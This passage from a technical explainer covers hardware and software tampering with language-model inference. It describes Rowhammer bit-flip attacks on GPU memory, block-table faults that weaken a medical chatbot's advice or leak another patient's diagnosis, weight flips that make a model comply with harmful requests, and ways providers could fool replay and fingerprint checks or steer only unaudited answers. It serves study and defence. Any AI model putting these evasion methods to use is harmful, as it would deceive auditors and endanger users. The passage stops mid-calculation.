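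Open pipeline networks are easier for an attacker to join. Dolatabadi and colleagues expect them to attract people with underused GPUs, whom the organiser would pay. An attacker could join one to plant a backdoor in a model that many people will download and trust. Publishing a malicious fine-tuned model is easier, but that model wouldn't have the reputation of a well-known project.

The number of models people train in either way is unclear but probably small. A company that wants to fine-tune a small open model can usually rent one suitable GPU and do the whole job there. The dishonest participants in the research on these attacks and defences were simulated. Even the most realistic test of the running-average check used 128 machines rented from Amazon, not strangers' computers.

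The clinics in the example could do the same if one of them, or a provider they all trusted, were allowed to hold the questions. If privacy rules forbid that, they should limit the project to partners they can identify and keep a record of each partner's updates. Testing the finished chatbot would reveal damaged answers but, as with a downloaded model, probably not a backdoor.

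## Can hardware faults alter activations during inference?

An attacker who can't get into the serving software may still be able to change the numbers it uses by disturbing the hardware that stores or processes them. Researchers have changed weights, program code and cache records this way while a model was running. Hidden states are harder to target because they exist so briefly, and an attacker who can cause faults usually has better targets.

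### Flipping a bit without writing to it

A GPU keeps most of its data in DRAM, a type of memory that stores each bit as electrical charge in a small cell. The cells form rows, and the hardware has to activate a whole row to read anything in it. Each activation slightly disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows. The charge also leaks by itself, so the memory refreshes every row at regular intervals (32 milliseconds in the GDDR6 memory of many NVIDIA cards). In a Rowhammer attack, a program activates the same row thousands of times between two refreshes, which can disturb a neighbouring cell enough to change its bit.

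The attacker's program reads only its own data, so the rules that stop one program from writing to another's memory don't prevent the attack. The program needs no administrator rights, but it must run on the same machine, with its data close to the victim's in memory, so someone who can only send prompts to the clinic's chatbot can't do this. A likelier attacker rents time on a GPU that several customers share. Google's Kubernetes service, for example, can let different users' programs take turns on one card.

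Newer memory chips track which rows a program activates unusually often and refresh the neighbouring rows early. A chip can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers also activate many other rows as decoys.

### Glitches, pulses and lasers

Attackers can also cause faults by briefly disturbing a chip's power supply (a voltage glitch) or disturbing its timing signal (a clock glitch), so that a circuit produces a wrong result. An electromagnetic pulse induces stray currents in the chip, and a focused laser disturbs selected parts of it.

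According to *BlockJack*, voltage and clock glitches may require privileged control of the machine or physical access to its power-management hardware. Electromagnetic attacks require the attacker to be close to the chip, and laser attacks usually require opening its package.

These methods could in principle change an activation while the processor computes it. But someone who can open a server's chips probably owns the server or works for its owner, and could install a hook instead. These methods make more sense against hardware designed to keep its owner out.

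### Flips in GPU memory

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) reported the first Rowhammer bit flips in the memory of a separate graphics card. They found eight flips across four memory banks of an NVIDIA A6000, a GDDR6 workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. In tests on five image-recognition models, flipping one well-chosen bit in a single weight cut accuracy by 56% to 80%.

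They had turned off error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the card can repair small memory errors. This setting is realistic, since *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found two cloud companies that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. Turning ECC on uses 6.25% of the memory and can slow the card by up to 10%.

*GPUBreach* describes an attack on page tables, the records that tell a GPU where each program's data is. A bit flip makes one of the attacker's entries point to another page table, which the attacker can then edit to read or write any part of the GPU's memory. Lin and colleagues used this to steal cryptographic keys and the weights of a language model. They also took control of the whole computer, even when the IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a GPU can reach, was on. Two other 2026 attacks, GDDRHammer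 and GeForge, also took over the computer but needed the IOMMU off (Lin, Qu and colleagues, *GPUThor*, 2026).

An attacker with this much access could add a steering vector to another customer's hidden states, as a hook would. *GPUBreach* comes closest to this by attacking the GPU code for matrix multiplication. Changing one branch in that code reduced some models' accuracy from as high as 80% to 0%. The weights were still correct, but the models computed wrong activations from them. Subtler changes would take more work, and an attacker could instead use the same access to edit the weights or replace the serving software.

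*GPUThor* greatly increased the number of bit flips. The table shows how many bits each attack flipped on an A6000 with ECC off. The counts for the first four attacks come from their own papers.

| Attack | Flips per GB on an A6000 | Defeats ECC? |
|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | 16 | No |
| GeForge | 18 | No |
| *GPUBreach* | 45 | No |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | No |
| *GPUThor* | About 114,000 | Yes, in part |

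Susceptibility to bit flips varies widely between GPUs. In *GPUThor*'s tests, the older *GPUHammer* attack caused 22 flips on the A6000 and 658 on an A5000. *GPUThor*'s own attack also worked best on the A5000, with about 377,000 flips per GB, and it worked on the A4000 and A4500.

### What error correction still stops

The A6000's ECC protects each group of 16 bytes separately. It repairs one wrong bit in a group and detects two. If three bits are wrong, it can handle them as a single-bit error, wrongly change another bit, and let the program continue with bad data.

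*GPUThor* reports an attack on four banks of the A6000 with ECC on. The attack caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair, and one that it missed. The same banks had produced 57,247 flips with ECC off, so error correction removed almost all of them. The comparison is rough because the two tests followed somewhat different procedures.

A detected error stops every program on the card, and someone has to reset it. The researchers caused about one such error an hour and estimate that this rate could keep a cloud machine out of service about 23% of the time.

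The card takes up to 10 milliseconds to stop after it detects an error. The researchers used this gap to take over the computer when the IOMMU was off. The one undetected error let them do it with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the final stage took under two minutes.

ECC defends better against an attacker who only wants to change an answer than these takeovers suggest. On the consumer card in Cunningham's tests, Mistral 7B needed about 26 milliseconds for each token, so a card that stops within 10 milliseconds would usually produce no altered answer. The attacker would need the rarer three-bit error or full control of the machine.

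### Is data-centre memory vulnerable?

The largest language models usually run on data-centre cards such as the A100 and H100, which use a different type of memory called HBM. *GPUHammer* cites tests in which bits in HBM2, an older version, flipped after about 20,000 row activations. The tests used programmable equipment to control the memory chips directly, which is much easier than attacking them through a GPU.

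This research does not include a demonstrated Rowhammer attack on HBM inside a GPU. *GPUThor* reports no bit flips in the 1 GB tested on an A30, which has HBM2. It also reports none in an RTX 4090 with GDDR6X, several newer cards with GDDR6, or an A10, which has the same graphics processor design as the A6000.

A failed attack doesn't prove that a card is safe, because a different attack might get past its built-in protection. *GPUBreach* reports that a security notice from NVIDIA lists four generations of GPU as possibly affected, including the Hopper and Blackwell data-centre cards. For now, the clinic would have more reason to worry about a small model on a rented A6000 than about a service running on H100s.

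### Why hidden states make poor targets

Weights stay in memory until someone stops or reloads the model, so a bit flip in a weight affects every later request until then. Cached keys and values stay in memory at least until the answer is finished, but a hidden state is needed only until the next layer has used it.

A rough calculation shows how little time this leaves. Mistral 7B has 32 layers, so at 26 milliseconds per token each layer takes about 0.8 milliseconds. In *GPUThor*, the most easily flipped cells needed about 12,300 activations, and the attack managed up to 110,000 in 32 milliseconds:

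32 ms × 12,300 / 110,000 ≈ 3.6 ms

A hidden state would normally be gone before a Rowhammer attack had disturbed the memory enough to flip a bit in it. The timings behind this estimate come from different cards, and a long prompt keeps a layer busy for longer, so some hidden states may be easier to hit. But the hidden state of a single new token is only about 8 KB and may never leave the GPU's on-chip cache, which Rowhammer doesn't affect.

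The attacker would also have to find the hidden state in memory and time the flip to the right layer of the right request. Even then, the flip would affect only that request, although it could alter the rest of the answer through the KV cache.

### What a random flip would do

Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Invisible Hands* that flipping randomly chosen bits in a language model's weights does not disrupt the model, which agrees with earlier research they cite. The way computers store numbers suggests that most random flips in activations would also be harmless.

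Suppose a hidden state contains the number 0.01 in FP16, a common 16-bit format. One bit holds the sign, five hold the exponent, which sets the scale, and ten hold the fraction.

| Bit flipped | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.01 |
| Any fraction bit | Between about 0.008 and 0.014 |
| One of the three lowest exponent bits | 0.02, 0.04 or 0.16 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | Almost 0 |
| Highest exponent bit | About 655 |

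If a hardware fault flips one bit of a 16-bit activation value smaller than 2 in size, the value becomes very large only if that bit is the highest exponent bit. About one flip in 16 would therefore be dangerous. The value would be one of thousands in the activation vector, but it could swamp the rest when the next layer rescales the vector.

Most random bit flips wouldn't hit a hidden state. In Kwon and colleagues' example, weights and the KV cache fill about 95% of the GPU's memory. If flips were spread evenly, about 5% would land elsewhere, and a sixteenth of those, or about one flip in 320, would hit the highest exponent bit. The true share for hidden states should be lower because only part of the remaining memory holds hidden states still in use. The same calculation gives about one in 50 for values in the KV cache, where a very large number might also damage an answer.

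These estimates are only arithmetic, and they don't cover faults inside the processor. A random bit flip that did change the output would also be more likely to produce gibberish than a believable wrong answer, so an attacker who wants a particular answer has to choose which bit to flip.

### Choosing weights or cached values

Two attacks change a model's behavior by flipping chosen bits in its weights. PrisonBreak, by Coalson and colleagues, needs at most 25 bit flips to make a model comply with harmful requests. TFL, by Guo and colleagues, makes a model give an answer the attacker chose to selected prompts. Both groups flipped bits in real memory, in a GPU for PrisonBreak and in a computer's main memory for TFL.

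Keeping the weights private may not protect the clinic from this kind of attack. Almalky and colleagues choose which bits to flip using public text and a public model with the same architecture. They look for the layer that most changes the spread of the activations, which is the second layer in Llama-2-7B. In that layer, they favour large weights that multiply large activations, and test the effect of flipping each weight's highest bit.

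They report that the same locations remain vulnerable after someone fine-tunes the model for another task. They tested the attack on six open models, with weights stored in 8 or 4 bits. It can damage a model's answers or push the model towards one predetermined category, which is cruder than making the clinic's chatbot recommend a chosen painkiller. The attacker must also work out where the chosen weights sit in the server's memory.

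*CacheTrap* searched for bits in cached keys and values that, if flipped, would make a model behave as the attacker chose. An altered cache entry disappears when the server discards it, so a later comparison of weights would find nothing. But according to *BlockJack*, *CacheTrap* reproduced *GPUHammer*'s flips separately from its attack on the cache, so it didn't show a real flip producing the intended answer.

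### Faults in the serving code

The code that runs a model is a more stable target than its activations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked PyTorch's compiler in *JITterFlip*. The compiler, which vLLM uses by default, prepares fast versions of a model's computation and reuses them. Some of its code runs on the CPU and selects which version to use and what work to send to the GPU.

Wang and colleagues narrowed 36,861 branches (points where the program chooses between two paths) in this code down to 15 useful targets. Flipping a single bit in any of five targets made the GPU skip or misdirect part of its work, so the model's answers became gibberish. Flipping a bit in any of the other ten made the software take a slow but valid path, so the model gave the same answer but took much longer.

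In a test of the attack with real Rowhammer flips on four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the slowed answers took 97 to 125 times as long as usual. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model, because PyTorch's code is public.

This attack affects the activations only when it makes the model produce gibberish, and it can't steer them towards a chosen answer. It would suit someone who wants to make the clinic's chatbot unusable or expensive to run. Two defences against bit flips, FaR and LM-Fix, failed to stop either the gibberish or the slowdown. Checking the answers can't catch the slow version, since the answers are correct, but an operator could notice the delay.

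### Sending a request to the wrong cache block

*BlockJack* describes a fault attack that changes the block table, which vLLM uses to find each request's keys and values in the cache. The attack gives a user a believable wrong answer without altering any of the model's numbers.

Each cache block covers 16 tokens. To find the entry for the token at position p, the engine looks up

block = T[⌊p / 16⌋]

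where T is the request's row in the table and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Suppose Ben and Ana both ask a medical chatbot about chest pain. Ben has crushing pain and a numb arm, while Ana writes that hers is mild and came on after a large meal.

1. The server puts the first half of Ben's prompt in block 7 and his symptoms in block 8. It puts Ana's in blocks 9 and 10.
2. Ana uses a fault to change one bit in Ben's row. The number 8 is 01000 in binary, and 10 is 01010, so a single flip turns one into the other.
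3. As the model writes Ben's answer, it reads Ana's symptoms where Ben's should be.

Ben's prompt, the weights and both sets of cached values are unchanged. In a similar example in *BlockJack*, the model's answer before the fault told the patient to seek immediate care because of a possible heart attack. After the fault, its answer attributed the symptoms to food and stress and suggested an ordinary appointment.

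Ana can also change her own row so that it points to Ben's block, and her answer may then reveal his diagnosis. In one test, a user who asked about flu got advice on treating stage 2 lung cancer. Changing a single entry leaked information in all seven models tested, which came from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families and had 1 to 9 billion parameters.

### Less urgent advice in 248 medical cases

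*BlockJack* used 248 scenarios to measure how often the fault makes medical advice less urgent. The victims' questions came from real messages to an online doctor service and covered 25 kinds of complaint. The attacker's question described a harmless cause of the same complaint. The experiments simulated the fault in software by overwriting the table entry directly.

Five language models then judged the answers. An answer counted as a covert downgrade if it recommended less urgent care than the original but still seemed to fit the patient's question. Covert downgrades occurred in 5.2% to 41.1% of cases, depending on the model and the judge. Most were by one step on a four-step scale from benign to emergency.

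The range is a poor guide to any one model's rate because the judges disagreed so much. Llama-3.2-1B had the lowest rate, 5.2%, according to one judge, but another judge gave it 31.9%. One judge rated about 92% of the altered answers as fitting the patient's question, while another rated only 54% that way. The researchers had checked each judge on 700 question-and-answer pairs, but only on whether an answer fitted its question, not on the urgency ratings, which matter at least as much here.

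Ana's choice of question also affected the result. When she asked about a different complaint, the advice became less urgent about as often, but the share of answers that seemed to fit fell by 11 to 19 percentage points. When she described a somewhat more serious version of the same complaint, downgrades became 8 to 13 points less common. A service devoted to one medical topic would therefore suit the attack, because Ana could easily guess what Ben was asking about.

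Ana also has to know which block holds Ben's symptoms. A newly started vLLM server assigns block numbers in order, so she can predict them. Once every block has been used, she has to guess, and a wrong guess may alter a stranger's answer or have no effect.

### Testing *BlockJack* on real memory

The researchers ran the physical test on a desktop computer with a 16 GB DDR4 module as main memory, using the CPU version of vLLM to serve Llama-3.2-1B. They tried each version of the attack ten times, with a limit of 90 minutes per attempt. Eight of the ten attempts to change Ben's answer succeeded, as did three of the ten to reveal his diagnosis.

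The researchers helped the attack in two ways that a real attacker couldn't rely on. They used a kernel module, which requires administrator rights to install, to place the block table on a part of the memory that they knew would flip. Without the module, an attacker would have to move the table there indirectly, which had worked in only 36 of 302 tries. The researchers also paused vLLM while they hammered, because its memory use slowed the attack. The hammering took a median of about 15 seconds, a pause that a user might notice.

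The test also doesn't match the usual way of running vLLM on a GPU. Since version 0.25, vLLM keeps the block table in GPU memory for most models, so an attacker would need GPU Rowhammer, which *BlockJack* leaves to future work. An older part of vLLM keeps the table in main memory and copies it to the GPU before each pass through the model.

In the physical test, only the lowest nine bits of each 32-bit table entry could point to another valid block, so *BlockJack* overstates the case when it claims that every bit is critical. Still, the table took up only 8 KB in that test, and a wrong entry is far more likely to matter than a wrong bit somewhere in several gigabytes of weights.

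The next table separates what researchers have done with real flips from what they have only simulated.

| Attack | What the flip changes | Done with real flips | Not done with real flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrisonBreak | Weights | Attack in GPU memory | – |
| TFL | Weights | Attack in main memory | – |
| CacheTrap | Cached values | Flips in GPU memory, separately from the attack | Attack on the cache |
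| *JITterFlip* | Serving code | Attack in main memory, four models | – |
| *BlockJack* | Block table | Attack in main memory, one model, with help | Medical scenarios, other models, SGLang and Sonar |

Yamamoto and Matsuura also studied bit flips in cached values, using software to change single bits in a block that several vLLM requests shared. They didn't test whether Rowhammer could produce those flips in real memory.

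### Has anyone used these attacks outside research?

The flips described here all come from researchers' experiments, which can't show whether criminals have used the same methods. An attack might also be hard to recognise, because a crash after a memory error looks like an ordinary hardware failure and a single altered answer looks like a model's mistake.

Cards with ECC record the errors they correct and the faulty rows they replace, so a sudden increase in either could reveal an attack. *GPUThor* warns that the count of corrected errors stops being reliable after a few thousand. The card also doesn't replace a row after an error it failed to detect. With ECC off, the card would have no corrected errors to count.

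The effort involved is a reason to doubt that many attackers would bother. An attacker has to share a machine with the victim, find memory cells that are prone to bit flips, and get the right data onto them. Doing so might change the advice one patient receives, while the same kind of flips in page tables could give the attacker control of the whole computer.

### Defences

Turning on error correction (ECC) is the first step for anyone running a model on a card with GDDR6 memory, and NVIDIA recommends it against Rowhammer. The clinic should check for itself that ECC is on, because some cloud companies leave it off and don't let customers change the setting. ECC won't stop someone from crashing the card repeatedly.

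A Rowhammer attacker has to run code on the same machine, so the clinic could guard against this by renting a whole server, which would also protect the weights and the serving code. Small organisations are the most likely to give up this protection, because sharing a GPU saves money for people who don't need all of it.

A more limited form of isolation is to give each customer a separate copy of the serving engine with its own pool of cache blocks, so a wrong table entry can't point to another customer's data. However, the operator can't process different customers' requests together, and copies that share a machine are still exposed to other faults.

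The *BlockJack* researchers reported the problem to the maintainers of vLLM and SGLang on September 15, 2026, and to those of Sonar, an engine based on vLLM, on September 24. vLLM confirmed it as a vulnerability on September 22. vLLM and Sonar then wrote patches that keep a second record of which blocks belong to each request. Before using the cache, the engine compares the two records and rejects any entry that doesn't match.

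Both patches stopped every corrupted entry in the researchers' tests. An attacker would have to change both records in the same way, which is much harder than flipping one bit. The comparison slows the engine, though *BlockJack* doesn't report by how much. It also doesn't describe a patch for SGLang, where the attack worked in simulation. The check protects only the block table, so a flip in a weight or a cached value would go undetected.

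Future memory chips could count how often a program activates each row and refresh the neighbouring rows before their bits flip. Stronger error correction could repair more wrong bits at once, but it would use more memory and reduce speed. Operators can't add either feature to the cards they already own.

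## Can an outside party detect that activations were altered?

Customers can't see whether a provider has patched its serving engine or turned on error correction. A customer who has a copy of the model can instead check the answers through replay verification. The customer or their auditor reruns the model on the recorded prompt and answer, then compares the result with what the provider reported.

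Checking an answer is faster than generating it because the verifier already has every token and can process the whole text in one pass, as an inference engine does with a prompt. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), this is often three to five times faster than generating the text token by token.

### Why honest runs differ

Two runs of the same model often give slightly different numbers even when nobody has tampered with them, because computers round their results and the rounding depends on the order of the steps. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, so adding 0.4 twice still leaves 100. If it adds the two 0.4s together first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

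A GPU adds thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that depends on the card, the software and the number of requests in the batch. The order affects how the sums are rounded, and the rounding differences spread to later layers and, through the KV cache, to later tokens. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test that gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the same prompt 1,000 times. The software always picked the highest-scoring token, so the answers should have been identical, but the model produced 80 different ones.

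A verifier therefore has to accept small differences, and an attacker can avoid detection by keeping changes within that tolerance, as the dishonest volunteer in Shi and colleagues' experiments did.

Setting the tolerance also means deciding which software an honest provider may use. On one model, switching from vLLM to Hugging Face's library changed the results about as much as compressing vLLM's KV cache to 8 bits. Karvonen and colleagues considered this difference too large to be normal variation and left the Hugging Face runs out of their main baseline, though another verifier could reasonably have kept them.

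### TOPLOC

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, have the provider save a small fingerprint of the model's final hidden state as it writes. For Llama 3.1 8B, the method works like this:

1. At every 32nd token, the server finds the 128 largest of the 4,096 numbers in the final hidden state. Rounding disturbs large numbers less than small ones.
2. It treats each of the 128 as a point, with the number's position as x and its value as y, and computes a polynomial that passes through all the points. A polynomial is a formula such as 3 + 2x + 5x², and 128 coefficients are always enough for 128 points. The calculation uses whole numbers, so it adds no rounding errors.
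3. The verifier replays the text, finds its own 128 largest numbers, and compares them with the values that the polynomial gives at those positions.

Each fingerprint takes 258 bytes, compared with about 262 KB for the full hidden states of 32 tokens. Most of this 1,000-fold saving comes from keeping one token in 32 and one in 32 of its hidden-state values. The polynomial only removes the need to store the positions of those values, which makes the fingerprint a third of the size it would otherwise be.

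The verifier compares each number's exponent, which sets its scale, and then its fraction, which gives the detail. It rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, if the average difference between fractions is more than 10 steps on a 128-step scale, or if the median difference is more than 8 steps.

| What changed between the two runs | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
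| Type or number of GPUs | At most 20 |
| Software for the attention step | At most 28 |
| Hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Hidden instruction to avoid discussing homelessness and poverty | At least 74 |
| Hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed detections. They chose the thresholds after looking at the differences between honest runs, so the lack of false alarms in those runs is unsurprising. The wide gap between 28 and 67 is better evidence that the method works. They also found that 8-bit weights were hard to distinguish from 16-bit ones, and they expect slight fine-tuning and small prompt changes to be much harder to detect.

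### DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues propose two checks. The first, Activation-DiFR, also uses a fingerprint, but it mixes all the numbers in the hidden state instead of selecting the largest. The provider computes

f = P · a

where a is the hidden state and P is a table of random numbers with only a few rows, for example 8. The provider and verifier generate the same P from a shared random number. The verifier computes its own f from the replay and measures the distance between the two. Random mixing roughly preserves distances, so hidden states that are far apart usually have fingerprints that are far apart too.

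Activation-DiFR detected a model with 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two output tokens. An 8-bit KV cache is harder to detect. For near-perfect detection on Llama 3.1 8B, Activation-DiFR needed 0.31 bytes of fingerprint per token and TOPLOC needed 0.63. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the provider and the verifier used different GPUs, they needed 7.25 and 32 bytes per token, respectively.

Token-DiFR checks how the software picked each token. vLLM adds random noise to the model's scores and picks the token with the highest total:

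z_i = score_i + T · g_i

T is the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and g_i is noise that the software generates from a number called the seed. A verifier with the same seed gets the same noise and can repeat the choice. It then subtracts the z of the provider's token from the z of its own token. If both picked the same token, the difference is zero.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. Token-DiFR adds no work for the provider. It detected 4-bit weights within 300 tokens but typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect an 8-bit KV cache.

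In another method, LOGIC, by Singh and colleagues, the provider records the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at selected positions, and the verifier compares them with the probabilities from its own replay.

### A steering vector at layer 16

Suppose the clinic pays a provider to run its fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and keeps a copy of the weights. The provider's server adds a steering vector after layer 16 of 32 whenever a patient asks about painkillers, so that the answer favours one brand.

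1. The server writes the steered answer and saves a fingerprint of the final hidden states as it goes.
2. The clinic later runs the same prompt and answer through its clean copy.
3. It compares its final hidden states with the fingerprint.

At each token, the provider's final hidden state is

h'_32 = h_32 + δ + Δ

where δ is the steering vector and Δ is the total change it causes in the later layers' updates, including through the KV cache. The clinic's replay gives h_32, apart from rounding. It doesn't matter that the answer itself reads naturally, because the clinic is comparing hidden states computed for identical text.

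The check succeeds if δ + Δ is clearly larger than the rounding differences. This seems likely for a vector strong enough to change answers reliably. But Shi and colleagues computed much smaller changes separately for each prompt, and these mostly escaped the four checks they tested.

The tests of TOPLOC and DiFR described above don't include steering. Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC with different models, hidden instructions and different numerical precision. Karvonen and colleagues tested DiFR with compressed weights and caches, wrong seeds, a changed temperature and simulated bugs in picking tokens. Hidden instructions come closest to steering, but *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) presents theory and experiments in favour of evaluating prompt tampering and activation tampering separately. The code for DiFR is public and works with vLLM, so researchers could run it on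 a steered model and measure how strong a steering vector has to be for the check to detect it.

### Faking the fingerprint afterwards

A dishonest provider can pass any check that relies only on a fingerprint. It generates the answer with the steering vector, removes the vector, runs the clean model over the finished text, and saves the fingerprint from that second run. When the clinic replays the text, it repeats the same calculation, so the fingerprints match.

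TOPLOC, LOGIC and Activation-DiFR show that the model would compute the hidden states if it read the text, but not that it wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues raise this objection against TOPLOC and LOGIC, and it applies equally to Activation-DiFR. Ong and colleagues acknowledge a version of the problem, in which a small model writes the answer and the large one only produces the fingerprint.

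Karvonen and colleagues reply that faking the fingerprint removes the financial reason to cheat, because a provider that runs a cheaper model to save money would have to run the correct one as well. But this doesn't deter a provider that steers, because it already has the correct model loaded and the extra pass would take perhaps a fifth to a third of the time the answer took to write. Fingerprints are therefore weakest against providers that alter activations.

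### What a shared seed adds

Token-DiFR makes this trick much harder. If the clinic chooses the seed, the provider has to return the tokens the clean model would have picked with it. Where steering changes the wording, the provider's token usually differs from the clinic's.

The clinic must choose the seed, because otherwise the provider could run the clean model with many seeds and keep an answer it liked. A brand that the clean model recommends once in 100 answers would turn up after about 100 tries. The provider could also pick either token where two are almost tied, since honest runs sometimes differ there. This gives the provider little control because fewer than 2% of tokens differ in honest runs, though changing one word such as "not" could matter.

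A greater difficulty is that Token-DiFR averages its scores over many tokens, so a few steered answers would barely change the result. Karvonen and colleagues had a similar problem when they simulated a bug that made the software pick a token at random 1% of the time. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaging failed to detect one version of the bug, but scores that gave more weight to rare, large gaps detected it. The clinic would need such scores to notice a brand name that the clean model would almost never have chosen.

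Karvonen and colleagues recommend replaying a random sample of answers, because a fault that affects every answer shows up quickly. Selective steering takes longer to find. If the provider steers a share s of the answers and the clinic replays n of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one steered answer is

1 − (1 − s)^n

If the provider steers one answer in 1,000 and the clinic replays 100 a day, the chance that the clinic replays at least one steered answer is about 10% per day and 95% over 30 days. The clinic would do better to replay mostly answers about painkillers, where someone has a reason to interfere.

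The clinic could check without the provider's help by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software pick the highest-scoring token and removes the need for a seed. Karvonen and colleagues tried such spot checks on outside providers of Llama 3.1 8B. They warn that a dishonest provider could evade the checks by behaving correctly only at temperature zero.

### An honest provider with one compromised part

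Replay works better when the provider itself wants to find the tampering, because it already has the weights and prompts and doesn't have to show them to anyone else. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider an intruder who controls an inference server and smuggles out the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary answers. The provider checks for this by replaying answers with the recorded seeds on a separate server that has its own hardware and software.

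On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check limited the hidden information to less than 0.5% of what the intruder could otherwise send, with false alarms below 1%. Stealing a 1 TB model would take over 200 days instead of about one. Rinberg and colleagues tested hidden messages, not steering, but an intruder who steers the model would also make it pick tokens the replay doesn't expect.

Fingerprints also help when an intruder controls only a cache store or flips bits from another program, because the intruder can't replace the fingerprint that the honest server saves. The replay computes a fresh KV cache from the text, so it should expose a swapped cache or a request that read the wrong block, if the final hidden states change enough.

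The verification server must have a clean copy of the model and its code. If it loads the same backdoored computation graph as the main server, it will reproduce the backdoor and find no difference. Replay would also probably flag many untampered answers from services that reuse cached text at any position, because this alters the cached keys and values.

### Tests that see only the answers

Customers without the weights can still compare a provider's answers with those of a service they trust. Gao and colleagues audited Llama endpoints by collecting answers to the same prompts from both sources and measuring how much the two sets of text differed. The rank-based uniformity test checks whether one answer from the provider ranks unusually high or low among about 100 from a trusted local copy. Karvonen and colleagues note that this test can't reliably detect when a provider uses 8-bit weights.

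Bruckner's test, which uses one-word answers, is much cheaper, at about $0.21 per model for data collection. With all 40 combinations of question and language, its equal error rate was 7.3%, meaning it wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3% of different ones. With only eight combinations, or about 120 questions, the rate was 10.6%. The test was less reliable when the trusted answers came from a different provider.

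This test identifies which model is running, and nobody has reported trying it on a model whose activations have been steered. A steering vector that makes the model favour one painkiller might not change which numbers it picks most often.

Providers can also adapt to such tests. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) fine-tuned weaker models to imitate stronger ones on the kinds of questions that auditors ask. They report that the weaker models consistently passed representative tests and remained useful for ordinary work. They assume the attacker knows how the test works and what kinds of questions it uses, but not the exact questions.

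A provider might also recognise a test and answer only that honestly. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, studied this with image classifiers. Auditors of such systems often use sensitive queries, which are images chosen because a modified model is likely to label them differently. Hoque and colleagues prove that this sensitivity helps to give the queries away. If sensitive queries change their label more often than ordinary images by a margin m, a provider can separate the two kinds with an accuracy of at least

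(1 + m) / 2

Accuracy here is the average of two shares: the share of sensitive images and the share of ordinary images that the provider identifies correctly. For one method, m was 0.387, so the provider could reach at least 69% accuracy. In practice, detectors built for a known method recognised 96% to 100% of its queries.

The provider can then answer the sensitive queries with the original model. The auditor would need at least 2,589 sensitive queries, compared with 221 ordinary images, to have a 95% chance of seeing ten wrong labels. Sensitive queries still outperformed ordinary images in only a few cases, such as when the provider had prepared for a different method. One such case took 66 queries.

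These results may not carry over to language models, but the strategy would be especially easy for a provider that steers, because it only has to leave out the vector to answer a test honestly. Bruckner argues that simple questions are hard to recognise as tests because an auditor can reword them endlessly, though no one has tested how rewording affects the fingerprint. An auditor looking for bias about painkillers would have to ask ordinary questions about painkillers and compare many answers.

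### What the verifier needs

| Check | What the verifier must have | What the provider must do | Weakness against a provider that steers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR, LOGIC | Weights, full prompt and answer | Save and send fingerprints | The provider can compute a clean fingerprint afterwards |
| Token-DiFR | Weights, full prompt and answer, seed, and the method for picking tokens | Use the customer's seed | A few steered answers may not change the average |
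| Comparison of answers | A trusted copy of the model and many answers | Nothing | The provider can steer only selected requests |
| Bruckner's test | A trusted service that runs the same model | Nothing | Steering may not affect the test questions |

The full prompt includes any hidden instructions the provider adds, so a provider that keeps these secret will fail a replay even if it runs the right model and doesn't steer it.

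The clinic can meet these requirements because it owns its fine-tuned model. *FlashProve-Next* points out that customers of a closed model never have the weights, the complete prompt and the seed that replay requires. They can compare the model's answers only with those of another service that runs the same model, and that service often belongs to the same company.

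## Can encryption, proofs or trusted hardware prevent tampering?

Replay can detect tampering only after the provider has sent the answer, and only someone who has the weights can do it. Operators can also tag the stored numbers so that changes can be detected, attach a mathematical proof to each answer, or run the model on hardware that keeps out the machine's owner.

### Tagging the cache

The authentication codes that protect hidden states on a network can also protect a stored cache. The machine that stores a block calculates a tag from its contents and a secret key, and the machine that later reads the block recalculates the tag. If somebody without the secret key has changed even one bit, the tags will almost certainly differ. The engine can then discard the block and recompute it from the text.

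Encryption alone doesn't guarantee that activations haven't been changed. It hides the numbers, but with some methods, an attacker can flip a bit in the decrypted data by flipping the same bit in the encrypted data. Authenticated encryption adds a tag that lets the recipient detect such changes. According to *Shadow in the Cache* (2025), operators almost always store and move KV caches without any encryption, even when they encrypt the user's connection.

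The tag also has to cover what the block is for. Otherwise an intruder could replace Ben's block with an older, genuine block, whose tag would still be valid. *When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes VeilKV, a design that ties each private block to its model, owner and request. In tests with changed labels, altered encrypted bytes and shortened blocks, VeilKV rejected all 493,640 altered inputs before they reached the model.

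Such labels also prevent accidents. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, found that a shared store may look up blocks by little more than their text, so it can give one fine-tuned version of a model the keys and values of another. In their tests, this cut accuracy from 0.94 to 0.64.

The main cost comes from the size of the cache. For a model with 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers stored in 16 bits, every token takes

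32 × 8 × 128 × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes

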